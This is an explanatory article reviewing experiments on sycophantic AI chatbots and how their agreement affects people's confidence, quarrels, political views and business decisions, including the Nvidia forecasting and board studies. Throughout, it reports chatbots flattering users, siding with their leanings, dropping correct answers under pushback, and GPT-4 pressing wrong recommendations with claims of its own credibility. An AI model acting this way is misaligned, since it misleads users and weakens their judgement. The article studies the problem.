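The effects were smallest, though still considerable, in the live chat, where people discussed a quarrel they knew and had a stake in. Those who used the agreeable chatbot felt 25 per cent more in the right than those who used the critical one, which implies averages of about 5.2 and 4.2 out of 7. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75 per cent of those who had read critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read sycophantic ones.

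Sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view, and the researchers suggest this is why willingness to repair dropped. In an argument over a merger, the missing point of view might belong to the rival firm's managers, or to the finance director who keeps bringing up that firm's debts.

These experiments compared approval only with disapproval, with no neutral group, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The one-point gap in the live chat could therefore mean that the agreeable chatbot made people surer, that the critical one made them doubt themselves, or both. The gun-control experiment did have a control group, and attitudes moved away from that group's by similar amounts in both directions. This suggests that both effects could be at work, but people may not respond the same way in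 private quarrels as they do on political questions.

### Why a neutral tone and an AI label did not protect people

The two experiments with imagined quarrels also tested two possible safeguards. In one, the researchers wrote half of the replies in a warm, human-like style and half in a neutral, machine-like style. This made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Making a chatbot sound more like a machine would therefore probably not reduce the effect of its agreement.

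In the other, participants read identical neutral replies, but the researchers told some that a person had written them and others that an AI system had. On the seven-point scales, those told it was an AI rated the replies 0.64 points lower for quality and trusted the writer's integrity 1.09 points less. Yet the replies' agreement changed their judgement of the quarrel just as much. The warning banners that Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested also lowered people's trust without reducing the chatbot's influence.

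This matters for offices where the leader never uses the chatbot herself. An aide might ask a model whether the leader's plan is sound and put the answer in a briefing note marked "drafted with AI". If the result carries over, the leader will trust the note a little less but rely on it just as much.

Agreement had a larger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, making them feel more in the right and less willing to make amends. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest". In one experiment, people with a favourable attitude to AI were also more easily led to feel in the right. Dan Jurafsky, a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford and the study's senior researcher, said in a news release quoted by HealthDay that users know that models flatter them, but "what they are not aware of" is that the flattery makes them more self-centred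 and more morally dogmatic.

### Why people trusted the flattering model more

Users preferred sycophantic chatbots in both sets of experiments. Rathje and colleagues found that people consistently chose to talk to agreeable chatbots over disagreeable ones, and saw the agreeable ones as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. In Cheng and colleagues' live chat, people were 13 per cent more likely to say they would return to the agreeable chatbot with similar questions.

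Part of the explanation is that people enjoy praise. Cheng and colleagues cite research finding that people value seeing themselves as generous, honourable and upstanding, and seek out whatever supports that view of themselves. They also cite evidence that people judge an algorithm fairer when its decision favours them.

But vanity isn't necessary. Someone who believes she is right has good reason to think better of an adviser who agrees with her. Suppose an executive is 80 per cent sure that the merger is a good idea, and thinks a new chatbot is equally likely to be a good adviser, right 90 per cent of the time, or a poor one, right half the time. The figures are invented for illustration. From her point of view, the chance that a good adviser agrees with her is:

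0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

Suppose a good adviser agrees with an executive 74 per cent of the time and a poor one agrees half the time. If the chatbot agrees with her, the probability that it is a good adviser rises from 50 per cent to 0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50), or 60 per cent. If it disagrees, the probability falls to 0.26 / (0.26 + 0.50), or 34 per cent. The probability changes more for an executive who is 95 per cent sure of her view, rising to 63 per cent after agreement and falling to 22 per cent after disagreement.

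This reasoning is sound as long as the adviser's agreement depends on whether she is right. A sycophantic chatbot would have agreed either way, but she still takes its agreement as evidence that it is a good adviser. She then gives more weight to the next thing it tells her in support of the merger, becomes surer of the merger, and thinks even better of the chatbot. If an honest adviser objects early on, she thinks less of it and gives less weight to what it says next. The people whom Rathje and colleagues studied may have reasoned like this when they called the disagreeable chatbots biased, although the experiments did not test for it.

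People's preference for agreeable chatbots also affects which ones they use. An executive who tries three chatbots and keeps the one whose judgement impresses her selects for agreement, much as training on users' ratings did in the GPT-4o update.

### Longer use

The effects of one conversation may not predict those of months of use. Dana Calacci, who studies the social effects of AI at Pennsylvania State University and did not take part in the *Science* study, told Scientific American (*AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*) that sycophancy tends to get worse the longer a person interacts with a model. She called the study's measurements "a bit of a floor". Calacci and her colleagues also found that models reflected a user's political views back more often when they could accurately infer those views from the conversation, according to Penn State. An executive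 who uses a chatbot every day for a year gives it plenty of material for such inferences.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time*, by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, reports five preregistered studies on personal life, with 3,075 participants and 12,766 conversations. One of them, the longest experiment so far, lasted three weeks and used a sample that matched the United States census. Sycophantic chatbots immediately gave people the kind of emotional support they would usually seek from someone close. Afterwards, people expected to need more effort to feel understood by those closest to them, and they felt less need to discuss their dilemma further.

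Over the weeks, people continued to feel good after each conversation, but their intellectual humility did not increase and they became less satisfied with their social lives offline. The studies did not follow opinions on policy or business, so they don't show whether the hardening that Rathje and colleagues measured accumulates, levels off or fades between conversations. The reduced need to talk is the result most relevant to a leadership group. An executive who feels she has already discussed the merger properly may raise fewer of her doubts at the meeting.

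### How far the results carry over to leaders

None of these experiments specifically recruited people who make large decisions for a living. Participants in the *Science* study were 38 years old on average, and the effects held after the researchers controlled for demographics, personality and familiarity with AI. This suggests that the effects aren't confined to a vulnerable minority, and there is no obvious reason why chief executives would be exempt. But leaders may be more used to weighing conflicting advice, which would make them less susceptible, or more used to hearing that they are right, which would make them more susceptible.

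Leaders may also meet less sycophancy than the participants did. In the political experiments, chatbots instructed to agree produced the effect, but the standard GPT-4o produced no clear effect. The live chat about quarrels is better evidence about ordinary products, because the researchers matched the chatbot to commercial models. Those models date from 2025, and developers have reported lower rates of sycophancy since then. An executive whose current model usually raises objections would meet less sycophancy. But if she pushes back until it agrees, as the simulated users in Tang and colleagues' test did, she may meet as much as the participants did.

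People's reported views after a conversation also differ from their actions. Participants in these studies rated their attitudes and intentions minutes after the chat, and nobody lost money or a job by being wrong. Leaders act on their beliefs, usually later and after seeing other evidence. Decisions can even move the other way. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that conversations with a measurably sycophantic model brought people's choices closer together.

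The subject of the conversation also matters. Cheng and colleagues write in their preprint that they chose ambiguous quarrels with fairly low stakes, partly to leave room for people to change their minds. A merger has much higher stakes but can be just as ambiguous, and an executive may know less about the target company than participants knew about their own quarrels. She probably also has weaker convictions about the merger than most Americans have about gun control, so one-sided facts could change her views more.

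The findings about quarrels apply most directly to leadership groups, because leaders quarrel too. Suppose a finance director questions the chair's figures in front of the others, and she cuts him off. That evening she asks a chatbot whether she was wrong to do so. If she responds as the participants did, she will be surer that she was right and less inclined to apologise. The finance director may ask his own chatbot and become equally sure that he was right, and he may keep his next objection to himself.

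## An experiment in which AI advice moderated choices

John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann of Carnegie Mellon University asked people to make decisions, most of them with money at stake, rather than rate their views as in the experiments on politics and quarrels. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, they report that a chatbot that mostly took the user's side still made people's choices more moderate, moving them away from the way they had been leaning. The same conversations also made people more certain of their choices.

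### How the experiment worked

Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 American adults through Prolific in March 2026. They took their 30 tasks from an earlier study by Enke and colleagues so they could not pick tasks that suited a particular result. The tasks included dividing $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, and deciding how many gallons of cola to produce before knowing demand. Others were giving part of $3 to a stranger, working out the tax on a $50,000 income, and rating a policy that would raise household incomes but cause inflation. Seven tasks had a correct answer. In 24 of the 30, the choice could change somebody's pay.

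Each participant did ten tasks, and each task had four steps.

1. The participant read the task and answered two questions to check that she had understood it.
2. She clicked one of two buttons to show which way she was leaning, such as "Invest more in the ETF" (the stock fund) or "Keep more in savings".
3. The software gave her, at random, no chat, a chat with a standard model, or a chat with a more sycophantic version of it.
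4. She made her final choice and rated how certain she was.

The chats ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 and lasted about three minutes. Each began with a ready-made message describing the task and the participant's leaning, which most people sent unedited. The standard model had instructions to have a friendly conversation and keep its replies short. The more sycophantic version had one more instruction, which began "Help them feel confident in the way they're leaning".

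### How the researchers measured polarization

The researchers defined polarization on each task as the gap between the average choice of people who leaned one way and that of people who leaned the other. This differs from group polarization, because the participants never met or discussed anything with each other.

Suppose that, without a chat, people who lean towards the stock fund put an average of $700 into it, and people who lean towards savings put an average of $400 into it, a gap of $300. After a chat, the averages are $666 and $431, so the gap shrinks by $65 to $235. To compare tasks measured in dollars, hours and percentages, the researchers divided each result by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the choices of people without a chat were spread. If the standard deviation here is $300, the gap shrinks by 0.22 standard deviations.

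These dollar figures are invented, but they match the average result for the standard model. In standard deviations, the calculation is:

change in polarization = effect on people leaning up − effect on people leaning down

= −0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216

Without a chat, the two sides were 1.03 standard deviations apart, so talking to the standard model closed about a fifth of the gap.

### The standard model took the user's side, but choices drew together

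To check whether the chatbot was sycophantic, the researchers listed 201 considerations that might come up, such as "peace of mind" for the savings account. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, recorded which of them the chatbot raised. The standard model was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if it favoured the user's leaning, and 62 per cent of the considerations it raised favoured that leaning. Four research assistants labelled a sample of 160 conversations by hand. Claude's labels matched the assistants' 79 per cent of the time, and the assistants' labels matched one another 73 per cent of the time.

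Choices converged in 25 of the 30 tasks, and the change was at least marginally significant in ten of these. Only one task, in which people said what they would pay for two bags of coffee, showed a marginally significant change in the opposite direction. The researchers found no significant difference between moral and non-moral tasks, simple and complex ones, or tasks with and without a correct answer.

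The figure of 0.22 may overstate the effect. Three tasks offered only two options, so a person who had chosen one could move only towards the other, and even random changes of mind would bring the two sides closer. When the researchers replaced the choices in these tasks with ratings of how sure people were, the overall effect fell to 0.14, which was still significant. They also found a wording mistake in a task about carbon offsets, but leaving that task out made the effect slightly larger.

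The more sycophantic version was 59 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if it favoured the user's leaning. The choices of people who chatted with this version were not significantly closer together or further apart than those of people who had no chat. The extra sycophancy therefore cancelled the moderating effect but did not push people further in the direction they already leaned.

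### People became more certain as well as more moderate

Participants rated their certainty in two ways. Someone deciding how much of $3 to give away, for example, rated how sure she was that the best amount was within 10 cents of her choice, and how sure she was that it was on the same side of $1.50 as her choice. The table shows each chatbot's effect on the results compared with no chat, in standard deviations. The figures adjust for differences between tasks and between participants, so the first in the table differs slightly from the one above.

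| | Standard model | More sycophantic version |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two sides' choices | −0.21 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Gap in how sure each side was of its direction | −0.05 (not significant) | +0.12 |
| Certainty about the exact choice, tasks with a correct answer | +0.14 | +0.17 |
| Certainty about the exact choice, other tasks | +0.12 | +0.19 |
| Size of errors, tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.04 (not significant) |

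The standard model made people's answers more accurate, so some of their added certainty was justified. But a leader can make a better judgement and still be harder to correct because she is surer of it, as with the chair who lowered her forecast for the merger.

Conlon and Schwardmann take the rise in certainty as a sign that people found the advice informative. Results for the more sycophantic version make this harder to accept, because they suggest that people can become more certain without receiving better advice. That version had a smaller effect on errors than the standard model, yet it raised certainty more on tasks with no correct answer and at least as much on the others.

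A smaller experiment found the same split between choices and confidence. In *Feeling Right vs. Being Right*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 31 people three moral dilemmas, such as whether to tell a friend before her wedding that her fiancé had been unfaithful. Participants chose one of two options, discussed it with GPT-4o and chose again. One version of the chatbot praised the choice, another avoided disagreeing, and a third set out the pros and cons of both options.

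People changed their choice in only three of 93 sessions (3.2 per cent). Their confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by 9.0 points after praise, 8.4 points after the chatbot avoided disagreeing and 4.7 points after the balanced conversation. The study had no group that decided without a chatbot, so it cannot separate the effect of the balanced conversation from that of thinking for longer. But people discussed the same kinds of dilemma in all three versions, so the extra confidence after the two sycophantic ones came from the chatbot's manner.

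### Why agreeable advice might moderate people

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the information in the chatbot's replies outweighed its flattery. Someone who leans towards a choice has usually thought of the reasons for it and is more likely to have missed the reasons against it. So she can still learn more about the other side from a reply that mostly supports her.

Suppose an executive who plans a merger already knows four arguments for it, and a chatbot gives her five arguments for it and three against, about the same proportion as the standard model gave. If the five include the four she already knew, she has learned one new argument for the merger and three against it, and she will probably become more cautious. If a more sycophantic chatbot gives her six arguments for and two against, again including the four she knew, she learns two new arguments on each side and has no reason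 to change her view.

This example also helps explain why the experiment disagrees with the formal models. In Chandra and colleagues' model, the user treats every fact the chatbot reports as new evidence, so each favourable fact it selects strengthens her belief. A real user may already know most of the favourable points and be little affected by hearing them again. She may also discount the chatbot's enthusiasm, and some flattery may make her more willing to listen to its objections.

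Several results support the researchers' account. People made smaller errors after talking to the standard model. The share of supporting arguments predicted the change in people's choices better than the amount of flattery did, which agrees with Rathje and colleagues' finding that one-sided facts hardened political views more than validation did. People who had failed a comprehension question converged more than those who had understood the task (0.36 against 0.19 standard deviations), as one would expect if the chat filled gaps in their understanding, but this difference was not statistically significant.

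The data are evidence against some other explanations. If people had seen through the flattery and reacted against it, the more sycophantic version should have moderated them more, but it moderated them less. If the extra time to think had caused the moderation, the effect should have been larger on tasks where people spent longer, but it was not. Random answers could also draw the two sides together, but they would not make people more accurate.

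The experiment varied how agreeable the chatbot was, not how much useful information it gave, so this evidence is indirect. The results for the two models partly fit the account. With standard instructions, GPT-5.2 drew choices together by 0.24 standard deviations and the older GPT-4o by 0.18, although the difference was not significant. When told to support the user's leaning, GPT-4o still moderated choices by 0.09, while GPT-5.2 had no moderating effect. Perhaps the newer model followed the instruction more thoroughly. If so, a leader who tells a capable assistant to back her up could lose the objections that made its advice useful.

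### What other researchers expected

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, reached through the mailing lists of three academic groups. About 85 per cent correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic. 82.3 per cent expected a sycophantic chatbot to push the two sides' choices further apart, and only 10 per cent expected it to draw them together at least as much as it did.

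Most of the few who expected moderation thought that obvious flattery would backfire, so that more of it would moderate people more. The data support a different explanation. Only six of the 249 predicted both that the chatbot would moderate choices and that its sycophancy would work against moderation.

The 110 researchers who went on to make predictions for individual tasks expected a small effect, forecasting on average that the two sides would move apart by 0.08 standard deviations. The participants were those who answered an email, so they may not represent their fields. Still, the survey suggests that most specialists expect agreeable advice to make decisions more extreme.

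### Whether other chatbots and heavier use would change the result

The standard model's effect would matter less if the products people use were more sycophantic, so the researchers sent the same 60 opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About 65 per cent were less sycophantic than the standard model, and all were less sycophantic than the version told to support the user. The upward trend in sycophancy since 2024 was small and not statistically significant.

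This comparison covers first replies to short, mild messages, so it provides little evidence about what happens when a user argues back, as in Tang and colleagues' test. Because the paper dates from May 2026, it also leaves out the newest models.

On five-point scales, participants rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the standard model. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, although that result was only marginally significant. These differences are tiny, but they run against the earlier finding that people prefer agreeable chatbots, probably because the earlier experiments compared agreeable chatbots with critical ones, whereas both of these chatbots were agreeable. People may like agreement up to about the amount that companies already provide.

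People also asked for AI advice more on complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and less on moral tasks, where it was most likely to harden their choices.

The gap between the two sides narrowed by 0.26 standard deviations among the 1,029 people who used AI at least weekly, compared with 0.10 among the rest. Frequent users may have learned to get more out of a chatbot, or they may have trusted it more and so taken its objections more seriously. This compares different kinds of people, so it does not show that months of use make anyone more moderate. The chats in the experiment lasted three minutes, and the chatbot had no information about participants beyond what they told it.

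People who named sycophancy or flattery as a drawback of AI moderated their choices about as much as people who did not. Like Ibrahim and colleagues' test of warning labels, this result gives little reason to think that knowing about sycophancy changes how much the advice affects someone.

### Why the results differ from those on politics and quarrels

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* is a working paper, and neither of the teams behind the experiments on politics and quarrels appears to have published a reply. Its findings conflict with theirs less than the headlines suggest, because the three sets of experiments measured different things.

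| | Political opinions | Personal quarrels | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Rathje and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
| What people gave | Ratings of their views and certainty | Ratings of how right they were and whether they would make amends | Choices, most with money at stake, and ratings of certainty |
| Compared with | A chat about pets | A critical chatbot | No chat |
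| Earlier view | Often held for years | Formed in a quarrel, real or imagined | Stated minutes before |
| Result of an agreeable chatbot | More extreme and more certain | Surer of being right | Choices unchanged, certainty higher |

The comparison group matters most for the quarrels, because Cheng and colleagues compared the agreeable chatbot only with a critical one. A similar comparison would have changed the apparent result of the decisions experiment. The more sycophantic model left the two sides 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the standard model did. That comparison alone would suggest that sycophancy polarizes choices. A franker adviser would have brought people closer together, but those who used the sycophantic model were no more polarized than those who had no chat.

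The political experiments did have a suitable control group. Their results for ordinary chatbots are compatible with those of the decisions experiment, since neither found that a standard model made people more extreme. The results differ for chatbots instructed to agree, which made political attitudes somewhat more extreme but did not change choices about money and effort.

Part of this remaining difference may come from measuring attitudes in one case and choices in the other. In the decisions experiment, the conversations left choices unchanged but made each side more confident in its direction. Researchers who had asked only about confidence would have reported that views hardened. A person may feel surer that she is right without putting more money behind her view, particularly when the payoff depends on the amount.

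The topics also differ. A short conversation about gun control is unlikely to give most Americans a new argument, so if moderation depends on new information, it should be weaker on such topics. Participants in the decisions experiment had never thought about how to divide 100 hours of training between two horses, so almost any sensible comment could help them. Conlon and Schwardmann themselves write that sycophancy may have stronger effects where a person's identity or ego is involved.

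The experiment's moral tasks weakly suggest that AI advice moderates choices less when a person's identity is involved. The standard model drew choices together by 0.07 standard deviations on tasks that involved fairness or other people's welfare, compared with 0.16 on the rest. The difference was not statistically significant, and giving part of $3 to a stranger involves a person's identity much less than a political cause does.

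Confidence rose slightly with the default chatbot in the number puzzle used by Batista and Griffiths, which shows that novelty alone does not protect people. The chatbot chose the only new evidence participants saw, and they could not use what they already knew to judge it. Participants deciding how to invest or how much to give could weigh the chatbot's points against their own experience. An executive asking about her own industry is in a similar position, but one asking about an unfamiliar foreign market may be closer to the puzzle participants.

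### Leaders who have already committed themselves

Some of the tasks resemble executive decisions, such as how much to produce when demand is uncertain. But only the researchers saw which way participants were leaning, and participants lost nothing by changing their minds three minutes later. A chair who has announced a merger to shareholders would have to explain backing out to them, her board and the press.

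By then she has also probably heard the main objections and found answers to them. If the chatbot moderates people by telling them what they have missed, it has less to offer her. She would also write her own opening message, giving her reasons and probably putting her view more forcefully than "I'm leaning toward". Messages like that tend to get more agreeable replies. This suggests that AI advice would moderate her less than it moderated the participants. Her confidence could still rise, since the participants' confidence rose whether or not their choices changed.

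The opposite could also happen, because a leader whose staff rarely contradict her may hear fewer objections than an ordinary person does. If three of a chatbot's eight points count against her plan, her deputies may have raised no objections at all. None of the experiments tested people who had committed themselves in public, so they cannot show which effect is stronger.

The timing of the question probably matters in either case. An executive who asks a chatbot about a merger when she has only a first impression is in much the same position as the participants, and the advice may well improve her decision. If she asks after the merger is announced, she has more reason to seek reassurance, and a chatbot that gives mostly supporting arguments will give her plenty.

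## Managers who asked ChatGPT about Nvidia's share price

*Research* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025), a *Harvard Business Review* article, compared consulting ChatGPT with talking to colleagues among about 300 managers and executives. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic about Nvidia's share price and their forecasts became less accurate, while those who talked to one another became more cautious and more accurate. The experiments on politics, quarrels and everyday decisions recruited members of the public, and none compared a chatbot with colleagues.

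### How the experiment worked

*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes an experiment on forecasting the share price of Nvidia, which makes chips for AI. The price had risen steeply. Each participant looked at a chart of the recent price and privately forecast the price one month later. The researchers then randomly assigned some participants to discuss the share in small groups without AI, and the rest to ask ChatGPT about it without talking to any other participant. Everyone then made a second forecast, and a month later the researchers compared the forecasts with the actual price.

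| | Consulted ChatGPT | Talked to other managers |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in forecast | +$5.11 | −$2.20 |
| Second forecast compared with first | Less accurate | More accurate |
| Forecasts with decimals | More common | Less common |

The two groups began with similar expectations, so the consultations opened a gap of $7.31 between them. Çelebi reports the direction of the changes in accuracy and decimals but not their size. The researchers do not appear to have published a working paper with fuller statistics.

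The extra $5.11 made the managers' views more extreme if they already expected the price to rise, as the chart would have encouraged them to, but less extreme if they expected it to fall by more than a few dollars.

### Decimals as a sign of overconfidence

Nobody can predict a share price to the cent a month ahead, so the researchers treated a forecast such as $152.37 as a sign of overconfidence. This measure is indirect, because a manager may have copied a price with decimals from ChatGPT without feeling surer of it. People also tend to use round numbers when they speak, so managers who discussed their forecasts could have dropped the decimals without becoming less confident.

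The researchers could have measured confidence more directly by asking each manager, before and after the consultation, for a range she was 90 per cent sure would contain the price. A narrower second range would mean she had become more confident. Their reading is still plausible, because people who rated their own certainty in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment also became surer after talking to a chatbot.

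### Whether ChatGPT agreed with the managers

Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest five reasons for the difference between the groups, and none of them is sycophancy.

- ChatGPT probably assumed that Nvidia's past rise would continue, which is called extrapolation bias.
- Its detailed, confident replies impressed many of the managers, who gave them more weight than their own judgement.
- It lacks the wariness that a person may feel when looking at a very steep price chart.
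- Access to a sophisticated tool gave the managers an illusion of knowledge.
- The managers who talked to one another met other opinions, and did not want to look naive by giving an extreme forecast.

*What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) also supports the explanation based on extrapolation. Language models given past returns and price charts made short-term forecasts that continued the trend too strongly, although the returns of individual shares tend to reverse. The forecasts were also too optimistic, and their confidence intervals, the ranges meant to contain the outcome a stated percentage of the time, were too narrow. A manager who believed such a forecast would become more optimistic and more precise, as the managers in the experiment did, even if the model had no information about her view.

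This bias was difficult to eliminate. Balsinde (2026), a summary of a talk by Green, adds that the models largely show biases of this kind despite their demonstrable knowledge of the behavioural finance concepts that describe them. An executive could therefore get a correct definition of extrapolation bias from a chatbot, followed by a forecast that shows the same bias.

Sycophancy could still have contributed, because an average can hide it. Suppose that 70 managers out of 100 expect the price to rise and 30 expect it to fall. A chatbot that raises everyone's forecast by $4 changes the average by $4. A chatbot that agrees with everyone might raise the 70 optimists' forecasts by $10 and lower the 30 pessimists' by $10, and the average would again rise by $4:

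(70 × 10 − 30 × 10) / 100 = 4

To tell these apart, the researchers would need to report the changes separately for optimists and pessimists, as Conlon and Schwardmann did for people who leaned in opposite directions. They would also need to read the conversations to see whether the managers told ChatGPT what they expected. A manager who only asked where the price was heading gave it little to agree with. The study did not measure whether ChatGPT agreed with the managers, so its results are evidence that AI advice can harden a view, but not that sycophancy was the reason.

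### Confident advice that does not agree

A chatbot with an authoritative tone can mislead a manager even when it contradicts her. *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* (Walsh) describes a study of 72 people at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. They used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment, and the researchers logged all 4,339 of their prompts. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives a total of 244 consultants, so the 72 were probably those who tried to check the model's work.

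When these consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 usually responded with more statistics to support it. If they pressed further, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but kept the recommendation. If they still objected, it used a wider range of arguments, including claims about its own credibility. It did this even when the recommendation was wrong.

Tang and colleagues found nearly the opposite in newer models, which often gave up correct answers when a simulated user kept disputing them. The difference may come from the models or the tasks. Tang's user insisted on a particular false belief, while the consultants mostly asked for clarification and justification. In both cases, arguing with the chatbot was a poor test of its answer, so an executive cannot tell whether advice is sound from whether the chatbot defends it or backs down. The researchers recommend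 checking facts outside the chat. Walsh gives no figures for how many consultants changed their minds, so the study is better evidence about the model's behaviour than about its effect on people.

Managers may be particularly inclined to defer to such a tone. Batchelder (2026), in *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much*, reports a Charter survey of 5,002 workers who use AI. A third of the managers and executives said they trusted it over their own judgement, compared with 16.3 per cent of other employees. These are self-reports, and trusting a tool over oneself is sometimes correct, but they don't support the idea that seniority makes people more sceptical of AI.

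### One share in one month

The finding about accuracy is weaker than the finding about optimism, because it depends on what Nvidia's price did in a single month. Suppose, for illustration, that the average first forecast was $150, which would have become $155.11 after ChatGPT and $147.80 after discussion. If the price a month later was $145, the ChatGPT group's average would be wrong by $10.11 and the discussion group's by $2.80. If the price was $155, the ChatGPT group's average would be wrong by only 11 cents and the discussion group's by $7.20.

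The ChatGPT group's average forecast would have been more accurate than the other group's if the share price had been above about $151.46. That is only 1 per cent more than the first forecast, and a company's share price often moves by much more than that in a month. If Nvidia's shares had done better that month, the same advice and conversations could have led to the headline that AI improves executives' forecasts.

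Recruiting more managers would not have solved this, because they were all forecasting the same price. The researchers would have had to repeat the experiment with many shares over many months, including some whose price had been falling. If ChatGPT follows trends, it should make managers too pessimistic about the falling shares. Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks already had a correct answer when participants were asked, and participants made smaller errors after talking to a standard model.

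The shifts in the forecasts do not depend on the later price, so they are better evidence. But the experiment had no group that made a second forecast without ChatGPT or a discussion. If managers tend to become more cautious on reflection, part of the $2.20 fall came from reflection, and ChatGPT's effect was larger than $5.11. If they tend to become bolder, its effect was smaller. The managers who used ChatGPT also had nobody to talk to, so the $7.31 gap combines the effect of the chatbot with the effect of missing a conversation.

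The researchers acknowledge that the setting was artificial, that they used only one share, and that their version of ChatGPT had no live market data. Models that can search for news might do better. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity with a simple question, a structured one, and one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The recommendations still suffered from financial misconceptions, errors carried over from earlier steps, and outdated or invented information. The models could beat the market with suitable guidance and supervision, but an executive who asks a quick question the evening before a meeting would not be giving them that.

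### What colleagues added

The comparison with other managers is the experiment's main contribution, because a leader who consults a chatbot often does so instead of asking someone. Discussion may have helped partly through simple averaging. Suppose that five managers each make a forecast with a typical error of $10, and that their errors are unrelated. The typical error of their average is:

$10 / √5 = $4.47

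Five managers could more than halve their error by moving towards one another's forecasts, even if none of them knew anything special about Nvidia. But averaging doesn't remove an error that they all share. If all five had first asked a chatbot that added $5 to their forecasts, the average would also be $5 higher. Discussion can also make like-minded groups more extreme.

The researchers recommend using AI for a preliminary assessment and then having a team debate it. They did not test this combination, which the five executives in the merger example use when they ask their chatbots in the evening and meet in the morning. Managers in the experiment became more cautious when they talked without AI, but the experiment does not show whether they would have corrected one another after ChatGPT had made all of them more optimistic.

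A private AI adviser may also reduce how much a leader hears from colleagues. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which AI advises a chief executive privately and partly replaces the board's advice. The model is not evidence that boards are losing influence, but it describes a choice that the Nvidia experiment forced on its participants.

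That replacement is probably limited so far. Asia Financial's *4,000 CEOs Say No Impact From AI* (2026) covers a National Bureau of Economic Research survey of almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds regularly used AI, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week, and a quarter did not use it. The experiment's single consultation may therefore be closer to how many executives use AI than a long daily exchange would be.

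### An AI board against human boards

*Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* summarises an experiment with a result much more favourable to AI. Stanislav Shekshnia of the business school INSEAD and Valery Yakubovich of the Wharton School led the experiment, in which six boards of human executives and one board of AI chatbots discussed the same business case. Each chatbot acted as a separate board member, and the chatbots followed standard board procedure and shared a structured memory.

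*Aye, robot* (Stern, 2026) describes an assessment in which each board held a two-hour meeting on the same agenda and the researchers transcribed it. Human experts and AI assessors then rated the boards on eight criteria, including decision quality, use of facts, fairness of process and the performance of the chair. The AI board did better on almost all of them. Assessors wrote that the human boards kept going over their options and made little use of the papers they had received, while the AI board cited figures, reconciled discrepancies and agreed on concrete next steps. The AI board did worse on the informal and interpersonal side of governance.

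This experiment tested AI in place of directors, so it cannot show how AI advice changes a director's beliefs. Because it used only one AI board and one business case, it is also unclear how consistent the advantage would be. The assessors judged the quality of the discussion, whereas the Nvidia forecasts could be checked against the actual share price. A clear, well-documented decision can still be wrong, and Parra-Moyano and colleagues blamed detailed, confident replies, among other features, for misleading the managers in their study.

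Still, the result suggests using AI for something other than an opinion on a plan. Shekshnia proposes that boards use it to generate alternatives when management has presented only one option, and to point out when a member has not had a chance to speak or the discussion has overlooked a useful comment. If an executive asks for three alternatives to the merger, the model cannot complete the task by agreeing with her.

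The wording of such requests also affects the advice. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, tested models on ambiguous strategic, tactical and operational business problems. Resolving the ambiguities improved the decisions at all three levels, with the largest gain in how well they kept to the problem's constraints. In the merger example, an executive might state the highest price the company can pay and the debt it can carry, instead of asking whether the deal is affordable. Like the board experiment, this study graded the advice and did not track what managers came to believe.

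## The investor Geoff Lewis and other heavy users

The managers in the Nvidia experiment consulted ChatGPT once, but other people have talked to it for hundreds of hours. Some of them came to believe that they had made a world-changing discovery or found a hidden conspiracy. Chandra and colleagues set out to model these delusional spirals. In July 2025 several people in the technology industry feared that this had happened to Geoff Lewis, whose investment firm has a large stake in OpenAI. Lewis rejected that interpretation, and the public record consists of his own posts and other people's inferences from them.

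### What Lewis posted in July 2025

Lewis founded Bedrock, a venture capital firm, in 2018 after several years as a partner at another, Founders Fund. His profile on Bedrock's website, *Geoff Lewis*, lists the firm's assets as $127 million at launch and more than $2 billion in 2025. In November 2024, Lewis wrote that OpenAI had become the largest holding in two of Bedrock's main funds.

Lewis posted a video on X on 15 July 2025. Wilkins, in *A Prominent OpenAI Investor Appears to Be Suffering a ChatGPT-Related Mental Health Crisis*, quotes him describing a "non-governmental system" that had targeted him over eight years and "inverts signal until the person carrying it looks unstable". Lewis said that a single person had started the system and that it had harmed more than 7,000 lives and "extinguished" 12. The signs he offered included unanswered emails, partners who paused due diligence on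 a deal and never followed up, and whispers that he was brilliant but that something felt off. Much of this would be familiar to any investor.

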